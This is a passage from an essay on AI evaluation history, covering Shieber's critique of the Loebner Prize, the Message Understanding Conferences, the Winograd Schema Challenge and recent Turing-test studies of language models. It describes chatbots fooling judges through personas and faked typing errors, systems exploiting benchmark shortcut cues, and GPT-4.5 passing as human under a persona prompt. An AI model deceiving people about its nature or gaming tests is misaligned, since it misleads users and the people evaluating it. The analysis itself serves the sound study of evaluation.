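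Loebner never gave way on the yearly contest. In a letter to the magazine, published in *Letters*, he called himself "rabid" on the subject and pointed out that the committee had unanimously accepted the condition. He was much more willing to give up the 1991 rules. In the same letter he called the restriction on conversation a "horrible rule", and in The New Atlantis' *Correspondence* (2006) he wrote that the first contest was "rife with errors". He dropped the topic limit and, from 2004, arranged for each judge to compare one program with one person, as Turing had proposed.

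These changes answered Shieber's first argument but made his second harder to answer. Removing the topic limit made a nearly meaningless result more meaningful, but it also put real success further beyond what programs could do. Loebner (2001), in *Re*, an email to the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad, said he had tried to make the contest as "pure" a Turing test as possible. He had also required the grand prize winner to handle sound and pictures, and he would have liked to include robotics. Each step took the grand prize further from Shieber's condition that a task lie just beyond current technology.

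The frequent changes also weakened Loebner's claim that the contests would measure progress in AI. Between 1991 and 2006 the organizers changed the topics, the kind of judge, the number of parties a judge compared and the method of scoring, so a better result in one year might not have come from better programs. Loebner did not seem very interested in the measurements. When Salon interviewed him in November 2002, he called the entries' quality "gruesome" and had not read the previous year's transcripts.

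The last contest in the traditional format took place at Bletchley Park in 2018. The 2019 contest, in Swansea, had no confederates, and members of the public chatted with 17 programs that they knew were programs. Steve Worswick's program Mitsuku won for the fifth time. There were no more contests, and nobody ever won the $100,000.

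## How the paper is used in debates about AI benchmarks

The Loebner Prize ended in 2019 without having much influence on AI research. Researchers had long measured progress with benchmarks instead, which are fixed tests for scoring and comparing AI systems. Shieber had criticized this practice too, arguing that any behavioral test easy enough for the systems of its day must be too narrow to be scientifically interesting.

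Earlier in the same paper, Shieber recommends narrow tests, such as transcribing a spoken request to transfer funds. These tests produce numerical scores that don't depend on the opinions of lay judges, and organizers can set them just beyond what current systems can do. The two passages are compatible if, as Shieber roughly suggests in a footnote, narrow tests are good for measuring a system but bad for deciding what to research.

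### The Message Understanding Conferences

His evidence came from the Message Understanding Conferences, which a US Navy laboratory started in 1987 with support from DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. To attend, a research group had to enter a system in a test. In 1991 and 1992, the systems read news reports about terrorism in Latin America and filled in a form for each attack, with slots for details such as the date, the perpetrators and the victims.

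The organizers scored each system on recall, the share of the answers in the key that it got right, and precision, the share of its own answers that were right. If the key has 20 answers and a system gives 15, of which 12 are right, its recall is 60 percent and its precision is 80 percent.

Shieber wrote that the entrants were relying less and less on sophisticated language processing and more on spotting keywords and matching templates. SRI International, a research institute in California, is a good example. Its 1991 system, TACITUS, tried to make sense of the whole text. It had the highest precision of any entrant but mediocre recall, and it took 36 hours to process 100 messages. *Description of the FASTUS System*, by Hobbs, Appelt and colleagues, describes that processing time as too embarrassing to report. The team had also noticed how well the University of Massachusetts did with a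 fairly simple system.

For 1992 they wrote FASTUS, which looked for 253 trigger words, such as "hostage", and compared the phrases around them with 95 patterns. It skipped sentences without a trigger word. It processed 100 messages in 11 minutes, and only General Electric's system did significantly better. Some of its mistakes were absurd. In one report, it identified the vice president-elect, whose home guerrillas had bombed, as the attorney general's driver. FASTUS had a rule that nobody could be both, but the rule did not check the table that listed his title.

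Hobbs and colleagues point out that the conferences did not test understanding. Only about 10 percent of the text mattered and the forms had no room for nuance, so a simpler system suited the task better. They also expected to be able to adapt FASTUS to a new subject within two months. The simpler system still looks like a case of bigger springs, and Shieber was right that the test had stopped rewarding research on understanding. However, a fast program that extracts facts from news reports, unlike Weintraub's whimsical conversation program, is useful even if it understands nothing.

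The organizers had the same worry before Shieber's paper was published. For the 1993 conference, most groups had spent six months on the tasks, one of which used a form with 47 slots. The best system reached 57 percent recall and 64 percent precision. Grishman and Sundheim wrote in *Design of the MUC-6 Evaluation* that it was unclear whether the underlying technology had improved much. That December, a planning committee noted the drift toward shallow pattern matching and proposed three tests of deeper understanding for the next conference.

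Volunteers then tried to mark up a newspaper article by hand for each test, and had trouble with all three. The committee kept only coreference, which is identifying the words that refer to the same person or thing. It also added an easier task, finding names, and simplified the forms so that groups could build a system in weeks. The committee admitted that language technology might develop in ways it had not imagined, which would make its tests of understanding "irrelevant distractions". The trend Shieber described was real, but the organizers could also see it and change the test in response.

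### The case for shared evaluations

Some people who worked in language technology at the time credit shared tests with saving the field. US funding had largely dried up by the mid-1980s, after years of researchers promising more in each proposal and declaring the previous problems solved. Charles Wayne of DARPA restarted the funding by insisting on what the linguist Mark Liberman calls the common task method, in which every group works on the same task with the same data and the organizers score the results. Some researchers complained that it was like being back in first grade.

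Liberman thinks it worked for several reasons. Funders felt safe starting a project because nobody could fake the results, and they kept paying because they could see the scores rise. Researchers who had objected to two tests a year were soon testing their own systems every hour. Groups without funding also joined because they wanted to be part of the community that had formed around the tests.

In Shieber's story, the springs get bigger every year, but nobody comes any closer to flying. The common task method depends instead on small gains in score adding up to real progress. Machine translation provides some evidence that they can. In 2002, researchers introduced BLEU, a score that counts how many words and short phrases a machine's translation shares with human ones. Others then began tuning their systems automatically to raise the score, and this worked remarkably well, though one might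 have expected it to produce bad translations that scored well.

Kenneth Church supported shared evaluation and helped revive statistical methods in the early 1990s, but he later complained that researchers cared about scores and no longer about explaining why their systems worked. *On Challenges in Evaluation Methodology* (Dhar, Peng and Søgaard, 2026) includes his criticism in a review of 257 papers published between 1981 and 2024. It also describes a problem very like the one Shieber raised, in which a test contains cues that let a system succeed without the intended reasoning. For instance, some benchmarks ask whether a second sentence follows from a first, and a system can often guess the answer from the second sentence alone.

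Weintraub had to think of his trick himself, but a system that learns from thousands of examples can pick up a cue without its makers noticing, so they may believe the score themselves. Researchers have responded by building test sets on which these shortcuts fail. Like the committee when it made its changes in 1993, they treat the problem as a fault in a particular test, whereas Shieber thought it affected every test that current systems could pass.

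### How later writers cite the paper

Benchmark papers from 2025 and 2026 rarely cite Shieber's critique. *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (Jones and Bergen, 2025) cites it only as a record of earlier attempts at the test. *Generalizing the Turing Test to Interactive Agents* (2026) cites Shieber's 2007 paper on the mathematics of the test.

Some writers describe the 1994 exchange accurately. *Intelligent Conversational Bot for Massive Online Open Courses (MOOCs)* (2016) reports both Shieber's charge that the contest had no clear purpose and Loebner's defense of it as a measure of the state of the art. Others use events at the contests as an argument against Turing's own test. *Learning to Play* (2026) mentions that the 1991 winner misled judges by imitating typing errors, then discusses the faults of the Turing test. In *Beyond the Turing Test*, Marcus, Rossi and Veloso (2016)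 call the test "highly gameable", "at least in its standard implementations", and give Eugene Goostman as their example. Marcus (2017) left out that qualification and wrote that Turing's test is too easily gamed.

Shieber's objection was almost the reverse. He accepted Turing's open-ended test but criticized the contest's restrictions. He still distinguished the test from the contest in *No, the Turing Test has not been passed* (2014), which called the prize an "ill-conceived attempt at running a Turing-like test".

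Cohn's *On evaluating artificial intelligence systems*, a chapter in a report for the OECD, cites Shieber and "Turing Test Considered Harmful", a 1995 talk by Patrick Hayes and Kenneth Ford, for the view that using the test to measure AI is "misguided and inappropriate". This is half right about Shieber. He thought that researchers should not be working on passing the Turing test, because the science was not ready, but a test can be a poor target for research and still be a sound criterion.

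The confusion is older than Shieber's paper. *In Defense of the Turing Test and its Legacy* (2025) points out that in 1966 Weizenbaum described his experiment with ELIZA as a "striking form of Turing's test". It adds that by the time Hayes and Ford gave their talk, practical contests dominated how people understood the Turing test.

Shieber continued to raise the question of timing. In January 2015, AI researchers met in Austin, Texas, to plan successors to the Turing test. He told Science (2015) that a competition should be qualitatively beyond current AI, but not as far beyond it as a prize for space flight would have been in da Vinci's time.

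### Five principles for a prize

The Austin workshop led to a special issue of AI Magazine in April 2016, to which Shieber contributed "Principles for Designing an AI Competition". In the article, he also explains why he thought the Turing test would not work as an inducement prize, a prize announced in advance to get people to solve a stated problem. According to Cohn's summary, Shieber asks for occasionality, flexibility, transparency, absoluteness and reasonableness.

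Occasionality means giving the award only when somebody deserves it. Loebner wanted an award every year, and he wrote in *Why a Loebner Prize* that this certainty was itself the inducement. Absoluteness means that being the best entrant is not enough to win. The yearly prize did not meet this criterion either, although the grand prize for passing the full test set an absolute standard.

A reasonable goal is beyond the state of the art, but not impossibly far beyond it. The Loebner competition's grand prize was clearly out of reach in 1991, and its yearly prize had no fixed goal.

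Flexibility lets the organizers judge by the spirit of the rules. In 1991 the judges' rankings alone decided the winner, so the committee could not penalize Weintraub for choosing a topic that was really a style. Shieber thought at the time that Weintraub deserved to win for finding the loophole, but Weintraub might well have lost under the 2016 principles.

The contest did best on transparency, which requires that the public be able to inspect and replicate the results. An audience watched the 1991 conversations live, and Shieber could analyze the winning program's replies because he had transcripts. Replicating the result would have been harder, since Weintraub's program was a version of a commercial product and the verdicts depended heavily on who judged.

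The principles can conflict. If the organizers may refuse an entrant who has met the published standard but broken its spirit, the standard is not quite absolute, and entrants have to trust the organizers' judgment. Shieber accepted this kind of judgment in 1994, when he proposed replacing the contest with an award chosen by experts.

Shieber also applied the principles to the yearly "bake-offs" that funding agencies run between the teams they support. According to Cohn, he thought these reduce the variety of approaches and do not reward ambitious, risky ones. He wanted any numerical score used in a competition to have "headroom", so that a human-level score indicates human-level ability. A speech recognition system may score within a few percentage points of people on a benchmark and still fail to understand speech in other settings. He concluded that no general AI prize could satisfy all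 five principles in the near future.

### The Winograd Schema Challenge

One proposed successor to the Turing test, the Winograd Schema Challenge, came fairly close to satisfying them. Hector Levesque suggested it in 2011, and Scientific American reports that the company Nuance Communications offered $25,000 to the first system to win. The test consists of questions about pronouns, modeled on an example by the AI researcher Terry Winograd. In "The city councilmen refused the demonstrators a permit because they feared violence", the word "they" refers to the councilmen. If you change "feared" to "advocated", it refers to the demonstrators.

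The designers wanted questions that required common sense and that nobody could answer from word statistics. They rejected sentences like "The men ate the burgers because they were delicious", because a program could work out what "they" meant just by knowing that "delicious" rarely describes people. Every question had one right answer, so a program gained nothing by adopting a persona or changing the subject.

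At the 2016 contest, entrants had to do well on a simpler set of pronoun questions before they could attempt the main set, and none did well enough. Few people had expected them to. In a press report kept by the AI Incident Database, one interviewee said a perfect score would have astounded him. Yet by 2020 the best language models, built on systems such as Google's BERT, scored about 90 percent on a standard set of 273 questions.

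BERT learned from large amounts of text by predicting missing words, and its developers meant it for all kinds of language tasks. Other researchers then adapted such models to pronoun questions, so the contest had little to do with progress on those questions. This fits Shieber's view that the important advances would come from outside the contests.

It is less clear that the scores showed what the designers wanted, because the test was meant to rule out success by statistical methods, and systems using those methods succeeded. Researchers who reviewed the results in 2020 concluded that the field needed new and more probing tests. But the designers may have underestimated how much common sense a system can acquire from text. Language models can now work out what pronouns refer to in long conversations and in documents not written as tests, so the 90 percent score was probably an early sign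 of a real ability.

The challenge also shows how hard it is to follow Shieber's advice that a prize should target something "just beyond" current technology. The task was too hard for every entrant in 2016 but was nearly solved four years later. Sponsors would have had to choose the right moment within those four years, and in 2016 hardly anybody thought a solution was close.

### Language models and the Turing test

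Jones and Bergen, cognitive scientists at the University of California San Diego, tested language models in Turing's three-party format. Each judge exchanged messages with a person and a machine at the same time for five minutes, then said which was the person. The judges were undergraduates and paid online participants. The researchers prompted some models to play an introverted young person who knew internet culture and used slang, and they included ELIZA as a baseline.

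The figures below give the share of tests in which the judge picked the machine as the human. If the judges were only guessing, the share would be 50 percent.

| System | With persona | Without persona |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | 73% | 36% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B | 56% | 38% |
| GPT-4o | not tested | 21% |
| ELIZA | not tested | 23% |

With the persona, judges picked GPT-4.5 as the human much more often than they picked the actual human. They picked LLaMa 56 percent of the time, which was not significantly different from chance. Without the persona, both models failed the test.

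ELIZA's score shows how little a five-minute test can establish. The 1960s program fooled nearly a quarter of the judges, about as many as GPT-4o did. GPT-4o can discuss almost anything, and presumably failed because people recognized the way AI assistants write. Failing such a test is therefore weak evidence about a system's abilities, as Turing acknowledged.

The persona resembles PARRY's finesse in that a judge does not expect long or careful answers from a shy young person. But it does not excuse nonsense, and the judges could ask about anything. It may have helped mainly by stopping the models from sounding like assistants. If so, the prompt was a trick to reveal an ability the models already had, while Weintraub's persona hid the fact that his program lacked it.

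Whether GPT-4.5 passed depends on the conditions set for passing. The judges did worse than chance at telling it from a human, which meets the standard Shieber had applied to Goostman, but the conversations were as short as those he had complained about in that case. *The Turing Test Is More Relevant Than Ever* (2025) argues that a machine people could not tell from a human would score 50 percent, so GPT-4.5's higher score suggests a very simple version of the test in which the humans did badly. *A Rigorous Turing Test* (2025) complains that none of the many published studies has followed Turing's original instructions.

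These are reasonable objections to calling the matter settled, but the programs have changed a great deal since Goostman. In *My Conversation with "Eugene Goostman," the Chatbot that's All Over the News* (2014), Aaronson wrote that the sample conversation in Turing's paper, about Mr. Pickwick and Christmas, was far beyond anything a chatbot had managed. Current language models can easily hold that kind of conversation.

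The persona prompt was written for the test, but the models' developers wanted systems that could write, answer questions and produce code. No Loebner-style prize played a noticeable part in the models' development. Shieber had predicted something like this in 1994, when he wrote that the field's many small results might lead to a dramatic demonstration "at an unpredictable time in the future".

His general claim about narrow tests has held up less well. In 1994 he listed perplexity, which measures how poorly a system predicts the next word of a text, among the scores for such tests. The test covers one narrow task, and systems of the time could already take it. Developers later built language models by making them better at this task, and with some further training on dialogue, the models could converse about almost anything.

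Shieber could answer that nobody in 1994 knew which narrow scores would matter, and that lowering perplexity led to conversation only after researchers had found new kinds of neural network and far more computing power. Perplexity may also be an exception, because predicting what a person would write next is unusually close to what Turing asked a machine to do. But it was a test that systems in 1994 could handle, and working to improve the score did eventually produce programs that could converse.
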